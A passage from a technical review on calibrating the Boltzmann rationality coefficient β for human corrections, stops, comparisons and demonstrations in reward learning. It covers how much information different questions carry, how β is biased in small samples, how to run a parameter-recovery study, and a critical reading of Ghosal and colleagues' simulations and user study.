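A person making a correction chooses when to intervene as well as what to change. A full choice set would contain every combination of moment and change, plus doing nothing. It is simpler to split the likelihood into the probability of intervening at that moment and the probability of the change the person then makes.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied whether and when people intervene, using 120 participants who supervised a robot arm placing shaped blocks into holes of matching colours. The data include 3,585 corrections. They trained one neural network to predict the timing of each trial's first correction from seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. Another network used only the feature that a Boltzmann model would use, which compares the efficiency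 of the path from one moment to the next. The seven-feature network predicted more accurately whether and when people would intervene.

Efficiency still mattered, since removing it from the larger network made the predictions worse in three of the four analyses. But the result suggests that a β fitted to timing would reflect reactions to features of the motion that a stated reward might not include.

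*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a follow-up with 876 of these corrections, compared what people did after stepping in with what the robot was doing beforehand. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they intervene. In the tests used to choose the model's settings, it predicted the time left until a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, while models trained only on the corrected motion had errors of 1.12 and 1.18 seconds. But the corrected motion was more useful for working out the person's goal. Since the timing of a correction and the corrected motion carry different information, they probably need separate coefficients too.

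A limited literature search found no study that fitted β to corrections made under a stated reward. Ghosal and colleagues fit it only for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, and MIND MELD calibrates corrections against known correct actions. The block-placing study comes close, because its participants knew the goal and expected a bonus for each success, but its Boltzmann baseline is a neural network with a single input, which does not give a β per unit of reward. The follow-up study used a fixed noise level instead of estimating it.

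To fill this gap, an experimenter could pause the robot at a preset moment and ask the person for a correction. The person would no longer choose when to intervene, so the coefficient would describe only the quality of the corrections.

### Stops

Ghosal and colleagues model a stop as a choice among all the moments at which the trajectory could end. If it has T steps, there are T + 1 options, including stopping before the first step and letting it run to the end. Each option is worth the points earned up to that moment, so the probability of stopping at time t is

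P(t) = exp(β r(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ₀:ₖ)),

where ξ₀:ₜ is the trajectory up to time t and the sum runs over k from 0 to T. There are few enough options to list them all.

Suppose the five steps of a robot's path earn +2, +1, −1, −2 and +1 points. The running totals, starting from 0, are 0, 2, 3, 2, 0 and 1, so the best time to stop is after the second step. Over 20 runs, a participant stops there 12 times, stops one step too early or too late 7 times, and once lets the robot finish. They earn 51 points in total, and the fitted β is 1.39.

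This model assumes that the person can see where the robot will go. Someone who presses a button while watching the robot move also has a reaction time. If they always know the right moment to stop but press one step late, they earn 2 points every time and their fitted β is 0.59. The experimenter can avoid this by showing the whole path and asking participants to mark the stopping point. If calibration has to use a live button because the later system will use one, the model should include a reaction delay.

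Jeon and colleagues describe a simpler version with two options, switching the robot off or doing nothing, and Larian and colleagues use it too. Switching the robot off stands for a trajectory that follows the path up to that moment and then stays in place until the time runs out. This matters if the robot loses points by standing still. Suppose the robot in the example loses 1 point for each remaining step that it stands still. Switching it off after the second step then earns 3 − 3 = 0 points, while letting it finish earns 1. Participants therefore need to know what happens after they press the button, and the analyst has to score the stop by the same rule.

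The two-option version also has trouble with runs that the person never interrupts, because they have no particular stopping moment to compare with carrying on. The analyst can solve this by treating every step as a choice between pressing and waiting. Waiting keeps the option of pressing later, so the analyst has to value it like a move in a demonstration where two moves are available at each step. If the analyst uses soft values and the task is deterministic, this model is exactly equivalent to the choice among all stopping times.

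### Why equal coefficients do not mean equal reliability

A person with the same β for two kinds of feedback can still be much more reliable at one than at the other. The coefficient sets the odds between any two options, but the chance of picking the best one also depends on how many others there are. Suppose one option is worth 1 point and all the rest are worth nothing:

| Options | Chance of picking the best at β = 1 | β needed to pick it 73% of the time |
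|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 23% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 7.9 |

With 100 options, the best one is still 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as any other single option, but the person will usually choose one of the other 99. A demonstration usually has far more options than a comparison, so someone with the same β for both will make many more mistakes in their demonstrations than in their comparisons.

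The number of options also affects how much a system can learn from each human choice. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with the same β for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations revealed the most about an unknown reward when β was high, but comparisons revealed more when it was low. The researchers explain this with a small artificial problem in which many options reveal little about the reward. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of those options, whereas a well-chosen comparison excludes them.

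For comparing reliability, the share of attainable reward is a better measure than β. It is

(points earned − points from random choice) / (best possible points − points from random choice),

so random choice scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%. Ghosal and colleagues scale a robot's performance in the same way. The measure needs no choice model when the experimenter has the person's answers, and a fitted β can predict it for new questions. The table applies it to this section's examples and to the twenty comparisons from the earlier sections. For the demonstrations, it uses the soft-value β, and random choice means picking each move at random.

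| Feedback | Fitted β | Average points lost per choice | Share of attainable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.66 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.50 | 36% |
| Corrections | 1.00 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Stops | 1.39 | 0.45 | 73% |

The demonstrations and corrections have the same β, but the participant gets 36% of the attainable reward in the demonstrations and 57% in the corrections. The comparisons have the lowest β and the second-highest share of the attainable reward.

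The share also has a weakness, because it depends on how bad random choice would be. Suppose the robot in the corrections example had a sixth setting that broke it and cost 20 points, and the participant never used it. Random choice would then average −2 points instead of 1.6, and the participant's share would rise from 57% to 88% without any change in their behaviour. Their β would stay at 1.00, because the formula gives such a bad option almost no weight. The average number of points lost would also stay the same, so it is worth reporting alongside the share.

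A system that learns from feedback still needs β itself, but it also has to use the choice set that the analyst used to fit it. This is especially important for continuous changes, such as pushes and hand-drawn paths. If the reward falls off like a parabola around the best option, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

β = d / (2 × average points lost),

where d is the number of independent ways in which the person's choice can vary. Someone who loses 0.6 points on average has a β of 1.7 if the analyst describes their corrections by two numbers, and a β of 33 if the analyst uses forty. Software that combined the β of 33 with the two-number choice set would expect the person to lose only 0.03 points per correction, a twentieth of what they actually lose.

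## How many choices a stable estimate needs

The twenty comparisons in the running example gave a β estimate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.29, which is 44% of the estimate. The ten comparisons with a gap of 3 points supplied about four-fifths of the information, and the ten with a gap of 1 point supplied the rest. With better gaps, twelve comparisons would have given the same precision. The number of choices needed therefore depends heavily on which comparisons the experimenter uses.

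### The information in one comparison

Suppose the better path in a comparison is worth Δ points more than the other, and the person picks it with probability p. A right answer adds Δ(1 − p) to the slope of the log-likelihood, and a wrong one subtracts Δp. At the true β these contributions average zero, and their variance is

p × Δ²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × Δ²p² = Δ²p(1 − p).

This variance is the Fisher information in one comparison. With more than two options, the information is the variance of the reward across all the options, weighted by the model's choice probabilities.

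Questions with a moderate reward gap are the most informative about β. When the gap is close to zero, the question is hardest and p(1 − p) is largest, but the person is guessing, so β hardly affects the answer. When the gap is huge, nearly everyone answers correctly, so the answer does not distinguish a β of 2 from a β of 5.

Multiplying the information by β² gives (βΔ)²p(1 − p), which measures how well one answer determines β in relative terms. It depends only on the product βΔ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the equation

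βΔ × tanh(βΔ/2) = 2,

whose solution is βΔ ≈ 2.4. At that gap the person picks the better path about 92% of the time, or makes about one mistake in twelve questions. The best gap is 2.4 points for someone with a β of 1 per point and 24 points for someone with a β of 0.1.

Each answer at the best gap contributes 0.439 to the relative information, so the standard error after n answers, as a share of β, is about 1/√(0.439n), or 1.51/√n. That is 34% with 20 answers and 15% with 100. Getting down to 10% takes about 228 answers, and halving the error always takes four times as many. Other gaps do worse:

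| β × gap | Better option chosen | Relative standard error, 100 answers | Answers needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 41% | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | about 510 |
| 1.6 | 83% | 17% | about 280 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 15% | about 228 |
| 3.4 | 97% | 17% | about 280 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 34% | about 1,130 |

The error barely changes between 1.6 and 3.4, so a guess at β that is wrong by 40% does little harm, but one that is wrong by a factor of five can make the calibration several times longer.

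*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a way to know the reward gap between two options exactly. A planner learns what different allocations cost people from their comparisons, and pays them so that honesty is worthwhile. To estimate β, the planner offers a person the same allocation twice with different payments, so the gap is the difference in payment. The paper shows that, with high probability, the error after K such questions is at most of the order of log(K)/√K. The bound also grows with the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing a given option, so it becomes weak when people's answers are nearly certain.

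That is a practical problem for this design, because most people would almost always pick the larger of two payments unless the two were nearly equal. The resulting β would also describe how well they read prices, which may have little to do with how well they judge allocations.

An experimenter who only needs a group's average log β should usually recruit more people instead of asking each person more questions. Suppose log β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, and 30 people each answer 20 questions at the best gap. The standard error of the average is about 0.11. Asking each person 100 questions lowers it only to 0.095, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

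### Questions with more options

A choice among many options can provide much more information than a choice between two. For a given number of options, the most informative question has one good option, and the rest are equally bad. The table gives the results for such questions when the experimenter also chooses the most informative gap in reward between the good option and the rest.

| Options | Best β × gap | Best option chosen | Relative standard error, 20 answers | Answers needed for 10% |
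|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 92% | 34% | 228 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 85% | 22% | 98 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 79% | 16% | 49 |
| 26 | 4.2 | 74% | 12% | 29 |

One ten-option question is worth up to 4.7 comparisons. It saves time only if people consider all ten options and take less than 4.7 times as long as they would on a comparison.

Realistic questions provide less information than these limits. In the earlier stop example, the robot's path offered six stopping times, and each stop provided 0.85 units of relative information at the fitted β of 1.39, almost twice as much as the best possible comparison. Twenty stops at 0.85 units each therefore gave a relative standard error of 24%.

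### Choosing gaps before β is known

The best reward gap depends on β, which the experimenter is trying to estimate. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one value of the unknown parameters. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* notes that using such designs for logistic regression requires good initial estimates. According to *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015), designs that must work across a range of values typically spread the questions over more points.

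Suppose the experimenter expects β to be between 0.3 and 3 per point. Using only gaps of 2.4 points is ideal if a person's β is near the middle of this range, but mixing gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 points gives a more precise estimate if it is near either end. The table shows the relative standard error after 100 answers.

| Gaps | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2.4 points | 30% | 15% | 51% |
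| Equal numbers of 1, 2, 4 and 8 points | 22% | 21% | 28% |
| The best gap for each person | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Adaptive questioning uses each person's earlier answers to choose the next gap, with the aim of approaching the bottom row. Perception researchers have long used this approach. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes QUEST, a Bayesian method that sets each new stimulus at the current estimate of a person's threshold, the stimulus strength at which they reach a given accuracy. Later methods also estimate the slope, or how steeply accuracy rises with stimulus strength, and some choose the stimulus expected to provide the most information.

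In a calibration with known rewards, β corresponds to the slope of a psychometric function. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) explain in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* that experimenters often fix the slope in advance because estimating it along with the threshold takes many more trials. Calibrating β is easier because the stated rewards determine the point at which two paths are equally good, so only the slope has to be estimated.

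*Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* compared several adaptive methods in simulation. The PSI method, which is designed to include stimuli that people get right very often or very rarely, estimated slopes best. The comparison may overstate PSI's advantage, because the simulated people's responses often followed the type of curve that PSI assumes.

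A simple adaptive calibration keeps a grid posterior over β and updates it after each answer. For the next question, it chooses the gap Δ with the highest value of (βΔ)²p(1 − p), averaged over the posterior. The likelihood formula stays the same because each gap depends only on the person's earlier answers.

Starting with a fixed block of questions and then switching to the maximum-likelihood estimate works less well. Someone with a β of 3 who answers five questions at each of the four mixed gaps will get all twenty right 77% of the time. When that happens, the estimate is infinite and the gap computed from it is zero. A proper prior avoids this.

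Even when the adaptive procedure works, it is worth including some gaps smaller and larger than the best one, because answers at a single gap cannot show whether mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. A few of these questions should be easy enough to reveal lapses.

The other adjustment is for people who lean towards one side, such as the left-hand path. Estimating this leaning adds a second parameter. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* gives the best design for estimating both parameters together, in which the person chooses the left path 82% of the time in half the questions and 18% of the time in the other half. This means a β × gap of about 1.5 when there is no leaning. A calibrator who cares only about β can keep β × gap at 2.4 and put the better path on the left in half the questions. If the leaning is small, this balance stops it from affecting the precision of β much.

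### Perfect scores and upward bias

The standard-error formula is an approximation for large samples. With few answers, the participant may make no mistakes at all, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is then infinite. For comparisons at the best gap, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of this and of getting a reasonable estimate:

| Answers | Standard error by the formula | Chance of no mistakes | Chance that the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true β |
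|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 42% | 38% |
| 20 | 34% | 18% | 74% |
| 50 | 21% | 1% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 0.02% | 99% |

Large gaps make the problem much worse. When β × gap is 6, the formula gives a relative standard error of 34% for 100 answers, the same as for 20 answers at the best gap. But at this gap a participant gets all 100 answers right 78% of the time, which leaves no finite estimate, so the formula's 34% is of little practical use.

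Even when the estimate is finite, the errors are lopsided. Suppose a participant with a β of 1 per point answers 20 comparisons with a gap of 2.4 points:

| Mistakes | Probability | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | infinite |
| 1 | 32% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.58 |
| 5 or more | 2% | 0.46 or less |

The estimate rises by 0.31 if a person makes one mistake instead of two, but falls by only 0.19 if they make three. Chance variation in the number of mistakes therefore tends to push the average estimate up.

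The apparent size of the bias depends on how the analyst handles perfect scores. Dropping them gives an average estimate of 0.96, which hides the bias by excluding the luckiest participants. Capping estimates at 3 gives an average of 1.32, and capping them at 10 gives 2.56. The Jeffreys penalty gives an average of 0.98, which removes nearly all the bias in this example.

Reverdy and Leonard simulated choices among ten options with a true β of 4, drawing the options' known values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same upward bias appeared with fewer than about 50 choices, while the normal approximation worked well with more than 100.

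A second simulation had 100 options and three unknown weights, and the estimates were again too high when there were few choices. The width of each weight's range was roughly proportional to the size of the weight, which is consistent with using relative errors here.

The lopsided effect of single mistakes explains the bias more directly than Reverdy and Leonard's explanation, which is that a person with a positive β is more likely to pick the better option in any given choice, and this pulls the estimate up. Their explanation seems incomplete because the fitted model already accounts for the person's tendency to favour better options.

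The thresholds of 50 and 100 choices are useful rough guides, but they come from one true value of β and one kind of question. A choice among ten options usually provides more information than a pairwise comparison, so a study using comparisons would probably need more choices, especially if the reward gaps are poorly chosen.

A short calibration without a prior or penalty tends to overestimate β, which usually does more harm in reward learning than underestimating it.

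### Whether twenty answers are enough

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a small amount of calibration feedback is enough to estimate β well. They used four calibration rewards with five questions each, which gave them twenty answers for each kind of feedback. In an appendix, they report mean fitting errors of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops, and call the procedure highly accurate. The appendix does not give the true β behind these errors or define the error.

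Both omissions matter because the figure for comparisons is impossible under the most natural reading. The Cramér–Rao bound states that an unbiased estimator's variance is at least one over the Fisher information. With a true β of 1, an unbiased estimate from twenty comparisons therefore has a standard error of at least 0.34. If the errors are normally distributed, this implies a mean absolute error of at least about 0.27, more than four times the reported 0.060. Reaching 0.060 would take about 400 comparisons, all at the best gap.

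A biased estimator can beat the bound, but usually not by much. In the example with a gap of 2.4 points, the Jeffreys penalty gives a root-mean-square error of 0.31. A search restricted to values close to the true β could do much better, but only because the restriction already specifies β approximately.

The figure could be correct under other readings:

- **The true β was much lower than 1.** At a β of 0.1, with gaps of about 6 points, twenty comparisons have a standard error of 0.078 and a mean absolute error of about 0.06. That looks small, but it is 60% of the true value.
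- **The errors were signed.** Overestimates and underestimates would then cancel, and 0.060 would measure the bias of the procedure, not how far a typical estimate is from the truth.
- **Each fit used more data.** The main experiments used twenty answers, but the appendix does not give the number behind these errors.

Relative errors would not explain the figure, because unbiased estimates have a typical relative error of at least 34% at every β. If the true β was 1, squared errors would not explain it either, because a mean squared error of 0.060 corresponds to a typical error of 0.24, which is still below the minimum of 0.34.

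The errors for the other kinds of feedback do not settle the question. Twenty demonstrations contain hundreds of moves, so an error of 0.054 at a β of 1 is conceivable. The error for stops is harder to explain. If the simulated paths had 25 steps, as in the user study, even an ideal set of twenty stops would have a standard error of 0.12 at a β of 1, which implies a mean absolute error of about 0.10. All three errors are also oddly similar, since a long demonstration should normally determine β much more precisely than a single comparison.

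The broader claim is still reasonable for Ghosal and colleagues' purpose. Their simulation used coefficients of 0.1, 1 and 10, and the alternative to fitting was to assume 1 for all three. A tenfold error in an assumed β is 2.3 on the natural log scale. That is almost seven standard errors with twenty well-chosen comparisons, which is more than enough to detect the error.

Finer distinctions require more answers. An experimenter needs roughly 75 answers from each of two kinds of feedback to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in β between them at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that both kinds are as informative per answer as the best comparisons.

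### Counting the choices in a demonstration

A demonstration contains a choice at every step, so twenty demonstrations can provide much more information than twenty comparisons. In the step-by-step model with optimal values, each move adds information equal to the variance of Q over the moves available in that state. The twenty ferry trips in the earlier example contained 32 choices, 20 between the road and the ferry and 12 among the piers. At the fitted β of 1.25, they give a relative standard error of about 32%, slightly better than twenty of the best comparisons. Longer demonstrations can reduce the error much further, although a move adds no information if all the available moves are equally good.

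The moves in a demonstration depend on one another, because each move determines which choices come next. This dependence is harmless if the model is right, because the likelihood multiplies the probability of each move given the state the person has reached. The information from the moves can therefore still be summed.

Dependence between choices is more serious when the model leaves it out. Someone who misreads the value of a blue square may plan a route across blue squares, and the fit will count each step as a separate mistake even though they all come from one misunderstanding. The interface can also link mistakes. In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, the game ran at six steps a second, and the player's marker kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing, so a moment's hesitation could produce several bad moves in a row.

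Suppose each demonstration has 25 equally informative moves, and the contributions of any two of its moves to the slope have a correlation of 0.2. The 25 moves are then as informative as 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 4.3, independent moves. Twenty demonstrations contain 500 moves but are as informative as about 86 independent ones, so the true standard error is 2.4 times the one the usual formula gives.

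The analyst can allow for this by resampling whole demonstrations instead of single moves when computing the standard error. Resampling this way needs a reasonable number of demonstrations, so twenty short ones are usually better than four long ones with the same total number of moves.

### Running a parameter-recovery study

Formulas cover only simple designs, so for a real calibration the experimenter can simulate choices with a known β, fit the model to them, and check whether the fit returns that β. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* treats this check, called parameter recovery, as a crucial part of any model-based analysis. It can show that the sample is too small. It can also expose mistakes in the code, which the paper calls fairly likely.

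A recovery study for β could go as follows:

1. Write out the real task, including every question, its rewards and any rule for choosing the next gap.
2. Choose several values of β that cover the people the study expects to recruit. A pilot or an earlier study can supply the range. If neither exists, the range should be wide.
3. For each β, simulate 1,000 participants who each give 20 answers.
4. Fit each simulated participant with the same code, prior and limits that will be used on the real data.
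5. For each β, record the median estimate, the share of estimates within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, the share that are infinite or at a limit, and the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value.
6. Stop if, at every β, at least 90% of the estimates are within a factor of 1.5, fewer than 2% are infinite or at a limit, and at least 93% of the intervals contain the true value. Otherwise add ten answers per participant and return to step 3.
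7. Repeat the final simulation with new random numbers, to check that the design did not pass by luck.

The thresholds in step 6 are examples, and suitable values depend on how the experimenter will use the estimate. A thousand simulated participants per β are enough to measure a share of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with three points for 100 participants.

Comparisons at the best gap pass these tests with 50 answers. The mixed design with gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 points needs far more for participants with a β of 3. The normal approximation suggests that about 130 answers would put 90% of estimates within a factor of 1.5 of the true β. But 19% of these participants would have perfect scores after 130 answers, and reducing that share below 2% would take about 310. This problem would show up in a recovery study but not in the standard-error formula alone.

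If the design fails even with as many answers as the budget allows, the experimenter should change the questions. Sometimes more data would not help. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, researchers tried to recover how much different items varied in value for a person. Recovery was still modest after they removed the noise from the simulated data, so they suspected that the model had too many parameters.

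The simulated task should match the real one closely. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* took 100 sets of parameters per model from fits to real participants and simulated 100 sets of responses for each. When participants in the original study had seen different questions, each simulation used the questions seen by the participant who had supplied its parameters. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) recommends one core program that can present the task to people, simulate their behaviour and calculate the likelihood, which makes accidental differences between the simulation and the experiment less likely.

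The simulation should also use the same number of answers per participant as the real experiment. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* first tested recovery with 25,000 trials per participant, and the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.97 for all six parameters. With 200 trials, as in one of its real experiments, the correlation for one parameter fell to 0.85. The 25,000-trial test was useful for checking the code, but only the 200-trial test showed how well the parameters could be recovered from that experiment.

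Many studies report recovery as a correlation of this kind. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, for example, simulated 200 people with 200 trials each, drew β from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and found high correlations for every parameter. But a correlation depends on how widely the true values vary. If each estimate of log β has an error of 0.34, the correlation is 0.95 when the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.66 when their standard deviation is 0.3. A calibrator who needs each person's β should therefore look at the errors themselves.

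Recovery also varies with β. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* simulated players who chose 1,000 times between two slot machines with payout probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The fits recovered β best between 1 and 10. The comparison formula explains why, since the relative standard error for 1,000 choices is about 5% in the middle of that range and rises to about 11% at both ends. These figures assume the player has learned the payouts, which makes the gap about 0.6 and β × gap 0.6 to 6 over the range. The real errors would differ somewhat because the players also had to learn the payouts.

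*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* simulated values of β from 1 to 36 in a different learning task and had trouble only with very low values, where choices are close to random. A range copied from another paper may not apply, so the range that a task can measure has to come from a simulation of that task.

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* stresses that a successful recovery study is a best case, because the simulated people follow the fitted model exactly. It therefore helps to repeat the simulation with people who break the model's assumptions. For example, suppose people have a β of 1 but answer at random 10% of the time, and the analyst fits a model without lapses to comparisons with a gap of 2.4 points. As the number of answers grows, the estimate settles at 0.81 instead of 1, while its standard error keeps shrinking.

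## Tests of calibrated coefficients in simulation and with people

Parameter recovery shows whether a calibration returns the right β, but not whether a system that uses this β learns better rewards. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it does, first with simulated people and then in a small user study. In both, they compared a fitted β with the usual default of 1 in a system that learned an unknown reward from a few pieces of feedback.

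### Simulated people who follow the formula

The simulated task is a 10-by-10 grid with a goal in the bottom-right corner. Each of the remaining tiles has one of four colours, and landing on a tile earns the reward for its colour, so a reward function is a list of four numbers. The researchers scaled each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to one, and the system chose among 1,000 such candidates.

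In each test, the system first fitted β to twenty answers, five under each of four stated rewards. It then received five new pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and calculated a probability for each candidate reward. It averaged the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, and planned the best behaviour for the average. The researchers scored this behaviour by its normalised regret, the share of the attainable reward that it misses.

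They ran the second stage with the fitted β, the default β of 1, and the simulated person's true β. The fitted β did about as well as the true one for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, and the two curves largely overlap. Both did much better than the default when the simulated person was very noisy. When the person was more reliable than the default implies, the default did only slightly worse.

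The accuracy that a coefficient implies depends on the reward scale. Suppose two colours earn 0.5 points each and the other two lose 0.5. If everything afterwards is equal, a good tile is worth 1 point more than a bad one, and a person picks it 52% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 73% of the time at a β of 1. If two paths differ on ten such tiles, the gap is 10 points, and the person picks the better path 73% of the time at a β of 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time at a β of 1. The default β of 1 therefore implies that people make many mistakes when demonstrating a path tile by tile but almost none when comparing long paths.

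The default β can fail with only one kind of feedback because the reward list has a fixed length, so the learned reward cannot shrink to compensate when β is too high. Fitting β for a single feedback type may therefore help less in systems whose learned rewards can rescale freely, as many neural reward models can.

These simulations are a best case for calibration, since the simulated people obey the formula exactly and have the same β in both stages.

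### Why overestimating β does more harm

A system that assumes too low a β learns slowly, while one that assumes too high a β can become confident in the wrong reward. Suppose a system starts out considering the true reward and one rival equally likely, and a person then compares five pairs of paths. Under the true reward, one path is better by 4 points in four of the pairs and by 6 points in the fifth. Under the rival, that same path is worse by 1 point in every pair.

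The person's β is 0.3 per point, so they get all five answers right only 30% of the time. The table shows the probability the system assigns to the true reward when all five answers are right, and when the only mistake is on the 6-point question.

| Assumed β | All five right | One mistake, at the 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.3 (true) | 96% | 72% |
| 0.45 | 98% | 71% |
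| 1 | 99.8% | 38% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 0.3% |

If the assumed β is ten times too low, the system still favours the true reward, but only weakly. If it is ten times too high, one mistake outweighs four correct answers, and the system assigns the true reward almost no probability. After the mistake, an error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction makes little difference. This may explain how a β fitted to only twenty answers could do as well as the true one, though the fitting errors that Ghosal and colleagues report are hard to interpret.

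Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three propositions. The most useful one is the exponential penalty for mistakes mentioned earlier. If the true reward ranks the chosen option below another by some gap, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−β × gap). (At low β the probability can rise at first, if the choice was better than average.)

Another proposition is that a system becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. The proof compares a β of zero with the limit of infinite β, so it doesn't show that confidence grows steadily in between. Suppose there are only two candidate rewards and both favour the chosen path, one by 0.1 points and the other by 5. The system gives them equal probability at both extremes, but considers the second nearly twice as likely as the first when β is 1.

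The remaining proposition is that if people never make mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the system assumes. This is wrong as stated, and the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose path A has three more red tiles and three fewer blue ones than path B, and the true reward is 0.8 for red and 0.6 for blue. Path A is better by 0.6 points, so a perfect chooser takes it. At an assumed β of 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 65%. A reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue puts path A ahead by about 4.2 points and raises the probability to 99%, so the true reward is not a maximum-likelihood estimate.

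A weaker claim is enough for the argument. If a person makes no mistakes, then at any positive β the true reward assigns a probability of at least one half to each of their answers to a comparison, so no single answer can count heavily against that reward.

Underestimating β is harmful if the reward values matter and not only the resulting behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues measured the squared distance between the learned and true rewards, and the default β did worse than the fitted β even when the default was too low. They point out that quite different reward values can lead to the same behaviour. Averaging probably contributes too, because an uncertain system averages over candidate rewards that point in many directions, which makes the average shorter than any of them. An average that points the same way as the true reward but is half as long has a squared error of 0.25, yet it ranks all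 paths correctly.

### When the system chooses what to ask

A system that can request different kinds of feedback uses β first to predict which request will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these by giving the system either the correct coefficients or the default ones for each use.

In the main test, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The correct coefficients were particularly important for choosing which feedback to request. With a default of 1, the system overestimates the information it will get from demonstrations and underestimates what it will get from comparisons, which are its best source.

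In the next test, the true coefficients were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, so demonstrations were the most reliable feedback and the default of 10 was too high for all three. With the default, the system still mostly requested demonstrations but gave the answers far too much weight. The β used to interpret feedback therefore mattered more than the β used to choose which kind to request. In a further test, the default was again too high for all three, but comparisons were the most reliable. Both uses of β then had a large effect.

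Underestimating coefficients is therefore safer when interpreting answers than when choosing which feedback to request. A system that underestimates the coefficient for only its best source of feedback may rarely use that source, and treating each answer with low confidence does not make up for requesting less useful feedback.

### The user study

Seven people aged 21 to 58 took part in a grid task like the simulated one. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five stated rewards. The screen always showed the reward for each tile colour, and reaching the goal added 250 points. Sessions took about 45 minutes, and participants earned $20 an hour, with a minimum of $15, regardless of score.

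The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. Participants used the arrow keys to steer a marker that kept moving on its own at six steps a second. Each demonstration had at most 25 steps, or about four seconds. The screen showed the current score and the number of steps taken. Before each demonstration, participants could study the grid and the reward for as long as they liked.

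The comparisons were much easier. Participants saw two paths and a count of the steps each had spent on every colour, with no time limit. They could calculate each path's score from the tiles by multiplying each of the four counts by that colour's reward and adding the results.

Everyone had unlimited practice with both kinds of feedback and could ask questions. They then gave all 25 demonstrations, followed by the 25 comparisons. The reward stayed the same within each block of five, and the interface announced each change.

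For each participant, the researchers set aside one of the five rewards, fitted β to the answers given under the other four, and tested how well the system could infer the reward they had set aside. They repeated this for each reward, which gave five trials per person and 35 in all. The system learned from demonstrations alone, from comparisons alone, or from whichever of the two it expected to be more informative. The participants gave their feedback in a fixed order, so the third condition presumably used recorded answers instead of live requests.

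Two-tailed paired t-tests compared the results for the fitted β with those for a β of 1:

| Feedback used | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 | Fitted β better |
| Comparisons | 0.34 | No significant difference |
| The system's choice of the two | 0.0001 | Fitted β better |

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the result for comparisons to participants answering almost optimally, which left little to gain from modelling their mistakes. The asymmetry is consistent with this explanation, because a default coefficient that is too low for a reliable person does little damage. The large gain when the system could choose the type of feedback also fits the simulations, since the fitted coefficients let it favour the more reliable type.

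### How far the user study can be trusted

The p-values depend on what the t-test treated as an independent observation, which Ghosal and colleagues do not specify. Their error bars use all 35 trials. If the tests do too, the p-values are too small, because the five trials from each person are not independent. A participant with slow reactions is slow in all five, and any two fits for the same person share three of their four calibration rewards.

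The smallest p-value suggests that the tests used individual trials rather than each person's average. With seven personal averages, a p-value of 0.0001 would require the average gain to be 3.4 times the standard deviation across people, so the gains would have to be remarkably consistent. The average gain only has to be 0.74 times the standard deviation across trials if the test uses all 35 trials.

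If the tests used trials, the reported p-values can be converted into approximate values for a test on seven personal averages. The answer depends on how strongly the gains in one person's trials correlate:

| Correlation between one person's trials | Demonstrations | System's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The result for the system's choice of feedback probably holds, but the result for demonstrations may not. Publishing each participant's average gain would settle both questions. Even a sign test would give a p-value of 0.016 if all seven people had improved.

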